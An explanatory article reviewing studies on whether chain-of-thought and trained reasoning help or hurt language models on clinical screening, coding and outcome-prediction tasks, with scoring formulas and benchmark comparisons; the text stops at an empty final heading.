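# Why reasoning language models can be less accurate at clinical screening and classification

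## Reasoning models, screening judgements and how they are scored

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Reasoning models are language models trained to generate a long chain of intermediate text before answering. General models can answer directly, though users can ask them to reason first, and some models do so by default on reasoning problems. Researchers have tested both kinds on routine tasks that involve classifying clinical text, such as finding notes that mention self-harm or identifying patients who need urgent care. The extra reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy on these tasks and sometimes raises it.

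Research on classifying health care text with large language models is new and growing fast. *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) found 65 studies published between 2020 and the third quarter of 2024, 28 of them from the last nine months of that period. The studies most often used clinical notes, and their most common purpose was to support clinical decisions.

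### What makes a judgement screening-style

A screening-style judgement sorts a record into one of a few fixed categories to decide who gets further attention. A suicide-prevention team may want to find every emergency note that mentions self-harm. Each note is labelled yes or no, and the label often depends on one phrase. A triage nurse reads a paragraph of complaints and assigns one of a few urgency levels. Coding staff assign diagnosis codes from a fixed catalogue to a discharge summary, which amounts to answering a separate yes-or-no question for each code, and the right answer is nearly always no.

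Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of mental health screening in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*. In one, Shin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to screen for depression in two weeks of app diaries from 91 people. They scored the output against the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire, and counted 10 points or more as depression.

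That cut-off is a convention, so two people who score 9 and 10 may write nearly identical diaries but have different reference labels. Self-harm labels also have borderline cases. A note that reads "overdose in 2019, denies current thoughts" is a yes if the rule counts history and a no if it counts only the present episode. The people who wrote the labelling guide chose the rule, and medical knowledge alone doesn't reveal their choice, so a model whose prompt omits the guide can only guess which rule applies.

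An examination question differs from a screening judgement in nearly every way. Its author wrote it to have one defensible answer, supplied the necessary facts, and often made the candidate combine several of them. The diagnostic puzzles in medical journals differ even more, with a long patient history, an open list of possible diseases, and details that the editors kept because they matter. A routine note holds whatever the clinician had time to write, and most notes in a screening queue don't describe a case of the condition being screened for. An odd remark about a holiday may be the clue in a puzzle, but it is usually irrelevant in a screening note.

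### From a note to a label

For a direct answer, the evaluator builds a prompt from the instruction, the note and the permitted labels, and ends it at the point where the answer should start. One pass through the model then yields a probability for every possible next token. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *System1-Arena*, a benchmark of 92,125 short decisions, read off the probabilities of the label tokens and rescaled them to sum to one:

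p(label k) = P(label k | prompt) ÷ Σⱼ P(label j | prompt)

If "yes" has probability 0.06 and "no" has 0.54, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 0.06 ÷ 0.60, or 0.10. The evaluator flags the record if this number exceeds a chosen threshold. Many studies record only the word the model generates.

With a chain of thought, the model first generates reasoning, and the label probabilities then depend on both the prompt and that reasoning, written P(label | prompt, reasoning). Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, did this in two stages. They added "Let's think step by step" to the question and collected the model's reasoning. Then they fed the question and the reasoning back to the model with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is", and took the first capital letter it produced as the answer. If an early sentence in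 the reasoning misstates the note, the error stays in the input for everything generated after it, including the label. When the software samples the reasoning at random, as is usual in thinking modes, a second run on the same note can produce a different label.

Both routes end with a program that extracts the label from the output, and this step can determine which route scores higher. In Kojima and colleagues' tests on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, direct answers scored 12.7% with a closing phrase fitted to the answer format and 54.3% with the plain phrase "The answer is". Chain-of-thought answers scored 54.8% with the fitted phrase, 42 points higher than direct answers, and 52.3% with the plain phrase, 2 points lower.

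### Why researchers expected reasoning to help

The expectation that reasoning would improve accuracy came from arithmetic. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out. The accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The gain seemed to come from writing the steps before the answer, because the model performed about as well as with no reasoning when it printed a row of dots instead or gave its reasoning after the answer. Kojima and colleagues then showed that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", with no examples, raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on the same problems from 10.4% to 40.7%.

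Developers next trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which was trained to produce a long chain of thought through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. It solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for the general model GPT-4o. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an experimental model, rewarded only for correct final answers and a required layout, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same contest during training.

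The same sources give reasons to doubt that reasoning will help in screening clinical notes. Wei and colleagues found that a chain of thought brought little or no gain on one-step problems. On the easiest subset of one collection, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.8%. They judged that a chain of thought helps most when the task is hard and needs several steps, the model is large, and larger models alone have brought little improvement. Spotting a mention of self-harm rarely meets the first condition. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, accuracy on everyday commonsense questions fell from 68.8% to 64.6% with a chain of thought. OpenAI reported that human raters did not prefer o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o on some natural language tasks.

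In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found broader evidence for the pattern in 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Prompting models to reason raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

Trained reasoning may not share the limits of prompted reasoning, but its training has also favoured problems that need step-by-step reasoning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, removed every question from the first stage of training that an earlier model could answer correctly without a chain of thought. For the second stage, they chose 3,995 problems that had automatically checkable answers and were as hard as the model could still learn from. Qwen3 therefore learned its thinking mode from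 problems where a quick answer had failed, and few screening labels are of that kind.

Still, reasoning does help outside mathematics. In Chen and colleagues' tests, which span 87 tasks from phishing detection to forecasting, the most accurate model was Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons. It scored 81.1%, compared with 77.4% for GPT-6 Sol, the best model run without reasoning. The lead was 7 points on knowledge questions, but on text classification, the task type most similar to clinical screening, the best reasoning model led GPT-6 Sol by only 1.8 points. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap in either case.

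### What a study compares

That difficulty runs through the clinical literature too, because studies of "reasoning" make three different comparisons, often under one name.

The oldest method is to change the prompt. The evaluator asks a general model either for the label alone or for step-by-step reasoning followed by the label. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Getting a direct answer can be difficult because some general models write out their reasoning unasked. Sprague and colleagues guarded against this by checking how early the answer appeared in the output.

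Other studies run the same model with thinking switched on and off. This also holds the weights constant, and it tests the reasoning that the developer trained into the model. But answering with thinking off is also a trained behaviour. The Qwen3 developers taught it with separate data, including translation and creative writing, that had an empty thinking block before each answer. Switching thinking off is also not always the same as cutting the thought to zero length. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test on images and video, compared the two. In several models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, the prompts differ by a line or a flag, and scores were 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with a zero-length thought than with thinking off.

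Scores also depend on how long a model is allowed to think, so a result for "thinking on" is hard to interpret without knowing the cap. Chen and colleagues capped the reasoning of four open models at various lengths. With a cap of 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma scored 56.3%, down from 69.7% with no thinking. With longer caps, all four models scored higher than they did when answering directly. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, rose from 70.2% to 75.6% with a cap of 2,048 tokens.

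The remaining comparison sets a separately trained reasoning model against a general one, such as DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 or o1 against GPT-4o. These models differ in much more than reasoning. After its reasoning training, DeepSeek-R1 was trained further for helpfulness, readability and safety, and the safety training used a reward model built on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". If R1 flags more self-harm notes than V3, the cause may be the chain of thought or the safety training. The distinction hardly matters to a hospital choosing between two products, since it gets the whole package either way, but it matters a great deal for a claim that reasoning itself does harm. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off would be a cleaner test, but some current models don't allow it. Chen and colleagues could not turn reasoning off in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6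 Astra or Grok 4.7, so they used the lowest effort setting.

Direct classification is still available commercially. In October 2026, OpenAI made a service for questions with a limited set of answers generally available. The service runs on GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes the service as up to ten times faster than using the same model in the ordinary way.

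### Scoring the labels

To score a yes-or-no task, the evaluator compares each output with its reference label and counts true positives (TP, cases the model flags), false negatives (FN, cases it misses), false positives (FP, false alarms) and true negatives (TN). The usual measures are calculated from these counts, except the last, which needs a score for each record.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
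| Sensitivity (recall) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all records |
| F1 | 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) |
| AUROC | P(a random case outscores a random non-case) + ½ P(tie) |

For urgency levels or diagnosis codes, evaluators commonly compute such measures for each category and average them.

Suppose a service screens 10,000 records at 1% prevalence, so 100 are true cases and 9,900 are not. The model has 90% sensitivity, so it finds 90 of the 100 cases. A change of setting then lowers its specificity from 95% to 90%. The last column shows a useless model that never flags anyone.

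| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 90% | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 100 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| False alarms | 495 | 990 | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.4% | 8.3% | undefined |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 90.0% | 99.0% |

Five points of specificity double the false alarms. Before the change, a clinician who opened the flagged records found a true case in about one of every 6.5; afterwards it is one in 12. Accuracy drops by only five points and still stands at a respectable-looking 90%, while the useless model scores best of all. The reason is plain once accuracy is written another way:

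accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At 1% prevalence, sensitivity has a weight of 1% in overall accuracy. If a model's sensitivity fell from 90% to 45% and its specificity stayed the same, it would miss 45 more of every 100 patients with the condition, but its accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point.

Test sets can also hide the problem because researchers often enrich them with cases. If half of the 10,000 records were true cases, the same fall in specificity would lower positive predictive value only from 94.7% to 90%. For example, a study by Bartal and colleagues, which Morales Gil and colleagues include in their review, looked for post-traumatic stress disorder in women's accounts written after childbirth. ChatGPT-3.5, given no examples, had a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.20, so it missed four cases in five. A classifier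 built on numerical representations of the text did much better, with a sensitivity of 0.85, a specificity of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.81. Those three figures are consistent only if about half of the test records were cases. If one record in 100 were a case, the same classifier's positive predictive value would be about 3%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well scores separate people with a condition from those without it, without relying on a single threshold. A value of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect separation. In another study from the review, by Ohse and colleagues, GPT-4 estimated social anxiety scores from 51 interviews and reached an AUROC of 0.93, even though the best threshold for its estimates was 18 and the questionnaire's cut-off was 25. AUROC needs graded scores to measure separation across thresholds. When it is computed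 from yes-or-no labels, it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. The AUROCs in Bartal and colleagues' results, 0.60 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.80 for the other classifier, match that average.

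## The same model with and without reasoning on clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of reasoning on clinical text. It compared two prompts, one asking for the answer alone and one asking the model to reason first, and changed nothing else. It reports that 82 of the 95 language models tested scored lower across 87 tasks when prompted to reason. This is strong evidence about the effect of prompting a model to reason, but the underlying scores suggest the opposite effect for models trained to reason.

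### Ninety-five models and two prompts

The tasks come from *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from real clinical text by largely the same research group. It has 68 tasks from health-record notes or case reports and 19 from online consultations between patients and doctors. The tasks span nine languages, with 35 in English and 16 in Chinese, and the test sets contain 138,472 samples. Some are classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis or predicting whether a patient will die in hospital. Others involve extracting drug names from a note, assigning diagnosis codes, answering a patient's question or summarising a record.

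Both prompts contain the same task instruction and clinical text, with no worked examples, and differ in one line. The direct prompt reads "Return your answer in the following format. DO NOT GIVE ANY EXPLANATION". The reasoning prompt tells the model to work step by step and give a detailed analysis before the result. A script for each task then extracts only the final answer.

Tasks with fixed labels are scored by accuracy. Extraction tasks use F1, and the model gets credit for an item only if it also recovers the item's attributes, such as a drug's dose. Answers and summaries are scored with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference text. A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its scores on all 87 tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

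With the reasoning prompt, GPT-4o's score fell 3.5 points, from 44.2 to 40.7. DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored highest under both prompts, lost 1.6. BioMistral-7B, a small medical model, fell the most, from 20.4 to 10.8. Thirteen models improved, ten of them by less than a point and none by more than 2.2.

A single unlucky prompt wording could produce such a pattern, so Wu and colleagues wrote four more pairs of prompts and reran four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large, Qwen2.5-72B and Athene-V2, which is derived from Qwen2.5-72B. All four lost between 1.2 and 3.4 points with every pair. The check is convincing for general models of that generation, but it included no reasoning models.

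The study also reports that weaker models lose more, and supports this with a linear fit whose R² (the share of variation that the line accounts for) is 0.973. That figure appears to describe five averages rather than the 95 separate models, for which so close a fit would be remarkable. Wu and colleagues sorted the models into fifths by their score with the direct prompt and averaged the percentage loss in each. The top fifth lost 5.8%, the next three lost 6.7%, 7.2% and 8.6%, and the bottom fifth lost 9.9%. A straight line through these five averages gives the same R² as the study reports.

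Individual models vary far more. Losses in the top fifth range from 0.9% to 16.0%, and the bottom fifth includes both a loss of 46.9% and a gain of 9.1%. The pattern also depends on measuring losses as percentages. The top fifth lost an average of 2.4 points, the middle groups 2.4 to 2.6, and the bottom fifth 1.9. Weaker models lost about as many points as stronger ones, but those points were a larger percentage of their lower starting scores.

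### Models that were already reasoning

GPT-4o is a general model, so its two scores compare answers without and with reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons before it answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash does so by default. Telling such a model not to explain itself shortens the visible answer but doesn't remove the hidden reasoning. These models therefore probably reasoned under both prompts, and the reasoning prompt added a second, visible chain of reasoning. Their losses measure the effect of that addition.

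The BRIDGE paper tested Qwen3 with thinking on and off, so the effects of the two kinds of reasoning can be separated. The table gives overall scores from the paper, which also tried a direct prompt with five worked examples.

| Qwen3 size | Direct prompt, off / on | Reasoning prompt, off / on | Five examples, off / on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235B | 39.2 / 41.6 | 38.0 / 40.1 | 48.7 / 48.1 |
| 32B | 39.3 / 41.0 | 32.8 / 34.5 | 48.9 / 47.4 |
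| 30B | 36.2 / 40.9 | 36.9 / 39.4 | 47.4 / 47.0 |
| 14B | 36.8 / 40.2 | 34.6 / 37.1 | 46.6 / 46.8 |
| 8B | 33.9 / 40.0 | 33.3 / 37.1 | 45.5 / 45.2 |
| 4B | 33.3 / 38.5 | 33.2 / 37.0 | 42.8 / 42.7 |
| 1.7B | 22.0 / 26.3 | 22.8 / 27.7 | 34.8 / 32.9 |

With the direct prompt, every model size scored 1.7 to 6.1 points higher with thinking on. The 95% confidence interval for each score is about ±0.8 points, so most of these gaps are well beyond what chance would explain. Trained reasoning raised the average score, while prompted reasoning lowered that same average for most models.

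With thinking off, the reasoning prompt had little effect on Qwen3, changing the score by less than a point at four of the seven sizes. With thinking on, the prompt lowered the score by 1.5 to 6.5 points at every size except 1.7B, where the score rose. Adding a reasoning prompt seems to be a poor idea when the model already reasons before answering.

The placement of the reasoning may be part of the explanation. In thinking mode, the reasoning sits in a separate block, and the answer after it can be as short as it would be without reasoning. Reasoning requested in the prompt appears in the same output as the answer, so the script has to find the label within that text. When an output had no valid label, the BRIDGE scoring substituted a random one; in extraction and writing tasks, it counted the answer as empty. A badly formatted answer could therefore lower the score as much as a wrong judgement.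 Qwen3-32B lost 6.5 points in both modes, more than twice as much as any other size in the table, possibly because of formatting. Wu and colleagues themselves attribute the losses to errors that build up over long chains of reasoning and to reasoning that strays from the record.

With five examples in the prompt (last column), all the models improved by 4 points or more, and thinking no longer gave them an advantage. The 14B model scored 0.2 points higher with thinking on, and the other six scored slightly lower. The examples were picked at random, so they were not especially instructive, but they did show the expected form of the answer and something of how the original annotators had applied their labels. Without examples, thinking may have helped mainly by making up for the lack of that information.

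A test outside medicine supports this reading. *Much Ado about Prompting* had GPT-5.4 classify text messages from experiments, with either a minimal prompt or the full category definitions. With the minimal prompt, the model had to guess the labelling rule, and reasoning could lead it to a right or wrong guess. Reasoning changed accuracy by +9.5, −11.5 and +19.7 points on three labelling tasks. With the definitions in the prompt, the changes were −1.2, +1.2 and 0.0 points. On the task where reasoning had lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, the model was 45.4 points more accurate with the definitions and no reasoning than with reasoning and the minimal prompt.

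### Classification on its own

Most BRIDGE tasks aren't classification, so the overall average can be misleading about screening. OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b had the highest classification score of all 95 models with the direct prompt (70.9), but its overall score was only 37.2, seven points below GPT-4o's.

*BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, has a public leaderboard that lists direct-prompt scores for each task. Twenty-three of the tasks involve sorting a text into categories, not counting diagnosis coding, sentence similarity and tests of whether one statement follows from another. On these 23, Qwen3-235B averaged 68.4% with thinking on and 66.8% with thinking off. Qwen3-32B averaged 67.9% and 65.5%. Both models therefore scored about two points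 higher with thinking on, but the effect differed greatly between tasks.

| Task | Qwen3-235B, off / on | Qwen3-32B, off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from hospital notes (MIMIC-IV DiReCT, PDD) | 66.1 / 80.5 | 64.6 / 77.2 |
| Acute stroke in brain MRI reports (BrainMRI-AIS) | 95.1 / 97.4 | 96.3 / 97.0 |
| Adverse drug event in a text (ADE-Identification) | 80.2 / 79.4 | 80.6 / 78.8 |
| Gout flare in emergency complaints (GOUT-CC) | 87.1 / 85.9 | 85.7 / 83.5 |
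| Death in hospital (MIMIC-III) | 74.0 / 40.9 | 72.3 / 46.8 |

Thinking helped most with diagnosis, where a model has to combine findings from a long note. The gout and drug-event tasks are more like screening, since a phrase or two is often enough to determine the label. Thinking lowered scores on those tasks by 0.8 to 2.2 points, though differences this small might not appear again if the tests were repeated. The stroke task also depends on a short text, but thinking helped slightly.

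Predicting death in hospital is the striking exception. Qwen3-235B scored 74.0% on this task without thinking and 40.9% with it. Random guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so 40.9% means that the model's answers lean systematically the wrong way. This task also lowers the average for thinking, which led on the other 22 tasks by 3.1 points in the 235B model and 3.6 in the 32B. But Qwen3-Next-80B, which comes as separate thinking and instruct models, did better at predicting death with thinking, scoring 71.1% against 59.7%.

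The BRIDGE paper also has some evidence in favour of reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that, among models with at least 30 billion parameters released since January 2025, those with longer outputs under the reasoning prompt scored higher on English classification. But this result compares different models, and within a single model, longer reasoning chains went with larger drops in performance.

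### Thinking mode on medical images

Turning a model's thinking on and off avoids the problem of a second chain. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, did this with two models that accept images, ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used four radiology tasks:

- 1,192 yes-or-no questions about scans, such as whether a finding is present
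- 1,053 questions with short free-text answers
- naming the medical concepts shown in each of 2,000 images
- writing a caption for each of the same images

Thinking made little difference to the two question tasks. On the free-text questions, Gemini's accuracy fell by a relative 1.28%. The gains on concepts and captions were somewhat clearer, and Hong and colleagues conclude that thinking becomes noticeably useful only as tasks get more complex. That conclusion depends on less reliable measurements, however, because another language model judged the free-text answers and captions. Its caption scores agreed with those of three imaging professionals 70% of the time.

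The yes-or-no questions most resemble screening, and the prompt allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The researchers asked each question three times and checked whether the answers matched. With thinking on, consistency fell by 8.8% for Gemini and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL. Both modes used the same sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, so the longer reasoning chain seems to have created more opportunities for random sampling to change the answer.

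Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones may make better use of thinking on images. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking versions of two Qwen generations on about 720 medical questions that each involve several images. In Qwen3-VL, thinking lowered accuracy at four of five sizes, by 1.3 to 2.2 points. In the newer Qwen3.5, it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points at 2B but raised it by 3.2 at 4B, 7.2 at 9B and 5.6 at 27B. The losses are small enough to be noise. The loss at Qwen3-VL-2B amounts to 13 questions, compared with a gain of 52 at Qwen3.5-9B. Even the 27B model with thinking got only half the questions right, so they resemble diagnostic puzzles more than screening cases.

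### Tests of newer models on clinical text

In *When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), models wrote structured clinical notes from three sources, with and without reasoning. Turning reasoning on lowered GPT-5.4's overall quality score from 0.515 to 0.454, with a loss on every source. The scores for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B changed by less than 0.02. The paper presents the GPT-5.4 result as corroboration of Wu and colleagues' finding, but writing a note is a different task from choosing a label.

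Matching patients to clinical trials is much closer to screening. A model reads a record and decides whether the patient meets a criterion, or answers that the record has too little information to tell. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) tested a Qwen model with thinking on and off under matched settings. It measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, which counts rare categories as much as common ones. Thinking raised the score by 2.39 points on the TrialGPT dataset and by 2.95 on records from MIMIC-III, but lowered it by 2.89 on records from MIMIC-IV. The confidence intervals for all three differences include zero.

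On TrialGPT, thinking added 19 correct labels overall but lost six correct "insufficient" answers. On MIMIC-IV, it added one correct label overall but lost five correct "insufficient" answers and gained none in that category. This explains how accuracy could rise slightly while macro-F1 fell. These losses are small but matter in practice, because an "insufficient" answer prompts staff to look for the missing information. Thinking also made the median job take 2.3 to 4.3 times as long and cost 1.2 to 1.9 times as much.

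Reasoning had the opposite effect when the gap was in the rules rather than in the patient's record. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) tested how models apply published grading schemes, including the scale used in English diabetic eye screening. Some schemes have no grade for a finding, or two that cover it, and a model can "repair" the defect by assigning a grade that the text does not support, without saying so. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was told to read the scheme literally, reasoning made it less likely to do this in 23 of 40 matched items and more likely in one. When it was told to act as a screener, reasoning made repairs less likely in 17 items and more likely in three. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made fewer repairs with thinking on, and more often answered that no grade applied.

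Fewer repairs did not always mean a correct answer. The English scale assigns no grade to hard exudate (fatty deposits in the retina). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next graded it R1 (early disease) without reasoning and R0 (no disease) with reasoning, but the text supports neither grade. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose R0 in both modes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly reported that no grade applied, but both ran only with reasoning on, so the test can't show whether reasoning was responsible.

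## Reasoning models against general models, and which tasks gain or lose

Many clinical studies compare reasoning models with separately trained general models, and the reasoning models usually score higher. But their lead often comes mostly from a few tasks, and reasoning may explain only part of it because the models also differ in many other ways.

### Ten diagnosis codes

*Can Reasoning LLMs Enhance Clinical Document Classification?* (Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi, 2025) tested four reasoning models and four general ones on 3,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a Boston hospital. The study used 150 summaries with and 150 without each of ten codes from ICD-10, the international catalogue of diagnoses.

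A program first turned each summary into a list of standard medical terms, noting how often each term appeared and whether it was affirmed or denied. The models read these lists instead of the summaries and could answer only "Yes" or "No" to whether the summary contained the diagnosis. Each model classified every summary three times, and the majority answer counted. Consistency is the share of summaries that received the same answer all three times.

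| Model | Type | Accuracy | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 75.3% | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | reasoning | 73.8% | 69.9% | 82.8% |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 71.4% | 63.6% | 95.5% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 65.2% | 54.8% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | general | 71.9% | 70.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | general | 69.8% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general | 68.3% | 60.2% | 88.3% |
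| GPT-4o mini | general | 63.8% | 46.7% | 88.7% |

The reasoning models averaged 71% accuracy and the general models 68%. This gap depends heavily on which models are in each group. It would be 5.0 points without QwQ-32B, the weakest reasoning model, and 1.4 points without GPT-4o mini, the weakest general model.

The DeepSeek and Gemini pairs are more informative, because each pair comes from one model family. DeepSeek's reasoning model led its general model by 4.0 points, and Google's led by 3.4. Most of DeepSeek's lead came from one code, Z51, which covers care such as chemotherapy and palliative treatment. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that DeepSeek Chat found 3 of the 150 cases and raised no false alarms, while DeepSeek Reasoner found 112 and raised seven. Records probably seldom name "other medical care", so the model has to infer the category from the treatment. Over the other nine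 codes, gains and losses largely cancelled out, and DeepSeek Reasoner's average lead was only 0.7 points.

DeepSeek's results were mixed on diagnoses that a record usually names. The reasoning model's accuracy was 0.3 points higher than the general model's on sepsis and 1.7 lower on both heart attack and chronic ischaemic heart disease. But it was 5.3 points higher on high blood pressure and 16.3 higher on lipid disorders such as high cholesterol, where the reasoning model found 106 of the 150 cases and the general model found 49. General models scored highest on the two heart diagnoses. Llama 3.3 reached 95.0% on heart attack, and GPT-4o mini, the weakest model overall, reached 96.0% on chronic ischaemic heart disease.

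The largest loss in accuracy was on the code for combined hypertensive heart and kidney disease. DeepSeek Reasoner found 63 of the 150 cases and DeepSeek Chat found 102, with two false positives each. The reasoning model did worse even though this code requires combining several findings, which ought to suit it. The two Gemini models had the same accuracy here.

Average consistency was 84% for the reasoning models and 91% for the general ones, but a model can be consistent by always answering "no". On three codes, o3-mini gave the same answer in every run and found no cases. DeepSeek Reasoner was more consistent than DeepSeek Chat on five codes, including sepsis and both heart codes. Its consistency fell furthest below DeepSeek Chat's on Z51 and on the codes for long-term drug therapy and personal history of disease, where DeepSeek Chat answered "no" almost every time. On long-term drug therapy,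 the reasoning model's extra "yes" answers were not much better than guesses. It found 72 of the 150 cases but also raised 57 false alarms, and only 40% of its answers stayed the same across runs.

These results may not hold in a real coding queue. Half of the summaries for each code were true cases, and the non-cases had none of the ten codes, which probably made them easier to tell apart from the cases.

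### Death in hospital and readmission

Results are much less even when models predict what happens to a patient. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on hospital notes and tables of measurements. The models estimated the probability that a patient would die in hospital or would be readmitted within 30 days, so the study could report AUROC, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

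The study includes DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on and off, but its two most prominent scores come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. The model scored 88.42 with thinking on when predicting death from notes written in the first 24 hours after admission, and 97.89 with thinking off when identifying deaths from discharge summaries. The second task is much easier because clinicians write the summary after the outcome. The researchers removed words such as "deceased", but other clues remain. The score of 97.89 was the highest of any model on that task, so thinking can't have improved on it. On the early notes, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 (90.75) and GPT-5 (89.75) scored highest.

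The discharge-summary test is also small, with 200 patients, of whom 17 died. Moving one of those 17 from the top of a model's ranking to the bottom would lower its AUROC by 5.9 points, so differences of a point or less between the leading models mean very little.

An earlier version of the benchmark, *ClinicRealm* (2024) by Zhu, Gao and colleagues, later updated with newer models, compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. On discharge summaries, the two models identified deaths about equally well, with scores of 97.13 for V3 and 97.64 for R1. For predicting readmission, V3 scored 87.33 and R1 scored 58.18, not far above chance.

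R1's 29-point loss seems more likely to come from something particular to R1 or its output than from reasoning in general. On the same task, o3-mini, another reasoning model, scored 87.59 at its high effort setting, while GPT-4o, a general model, scored 75.89. The 2026 version of the study used a newer release of R1.

There is also some evidence from smaller models that reasoning hurts performance. Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, scored 88.39 on predicting death and 77.32 on predicting readmission. Two reasoning models of the same size did worse on both tasks. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, trained on medical examination questions, scored 83.84 and 67.33, and a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.17 and 61.69.

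When the models were given tables of measurements instead of notes, which one did better depended on the prompt. Zhu and colleagues compared a basic prompt with a longer one that added units, normal ranges and worked examples. For predicting death on MIMIC-IV, R1 trailed V3 by 4.4 points with the basic prompt but led by 7.1 with the longer one. For readmission on the same dataset, R1 went from 1.4 points behind to 11.2 ahead. On records of COVID-19 patients from a hospital in Wuhan, however, R1 went from 1.0 point ahead with the basic prompt to 4.1 behind with the longer one.

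The prompts encouraged all the language models to write out their thinking, so V3 also reasoned, and none of these comparisons tests reasoning against a direct answer. The gap between V3 and R1 reflects, at most, the difference between prompted and trained reasoning.

### Diagnosis, coding and readmission in 300 patients

*Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots on three tasks. Each chatbot was given sections of discharge summaries from 300 MIMIC-IV patients, with the diagnosis left out. It had to name the main diagnosis, give its codes from ICD-9 (an older version of the ICD catalogue) and rate the risk of readmission as low, medium or high.

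| Model | Type | Diagnosis correct | Codes correct | Readmission correct | Readmission F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | reasoning | 90.0% | 45.3% | 70.7% | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 85.0% | 40.3% | 72.7% | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | general | 85.0% | 42.7% | 41.3% | 0.41 |
| ChatGPT-4 | general | 84.7% | 40.7% | 33.0% | 0.32 |
| Gemini-1.5 | general | 79.0% | 14.7% | 40.7% | 0.41 |

o3 beat the best general model by 5.0 points on diagnosis and 2.7 points on coding, while R1 did no better than LLaMA-3.1 on either task. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if a language model rated its wording as similar enough to the reference, so some of those matches may be only approximate.

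The reported accuracy differences are much larger for readmission, where both reasoning models were about 30 points more accurate than any general model. But their F1 scores, averaged over the three risk categories, were almost the same as those of LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-1.5. A model can gain accuracy without raising its average F1 if it does well on the largest category and badly on the others. However, the reported figures are not quite consistent. Half of the patients had only one admission, which made them low risk under the study's rule. If those 150 patients made up the whole low-risk category, a model with 72.7% accuracy would have an average F1 of at least 0.47, whatever its errors were. The reported value is 0.42, so the 30-point gain needs to be checked before it is relied on.

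The study found no significant difference between any two models, but its main test was very unlikely to detect one because it compared each pair using only three numbers per model, one for each task. A paired comparison across the 300 patients would have been far more sensitive.

The reasoning models also wrote much longer explanations of their readmission ratings, averaging 612 words for R1 and 1,112 for o3, compared with 54 for the general models.

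### Breast ultrasound reports

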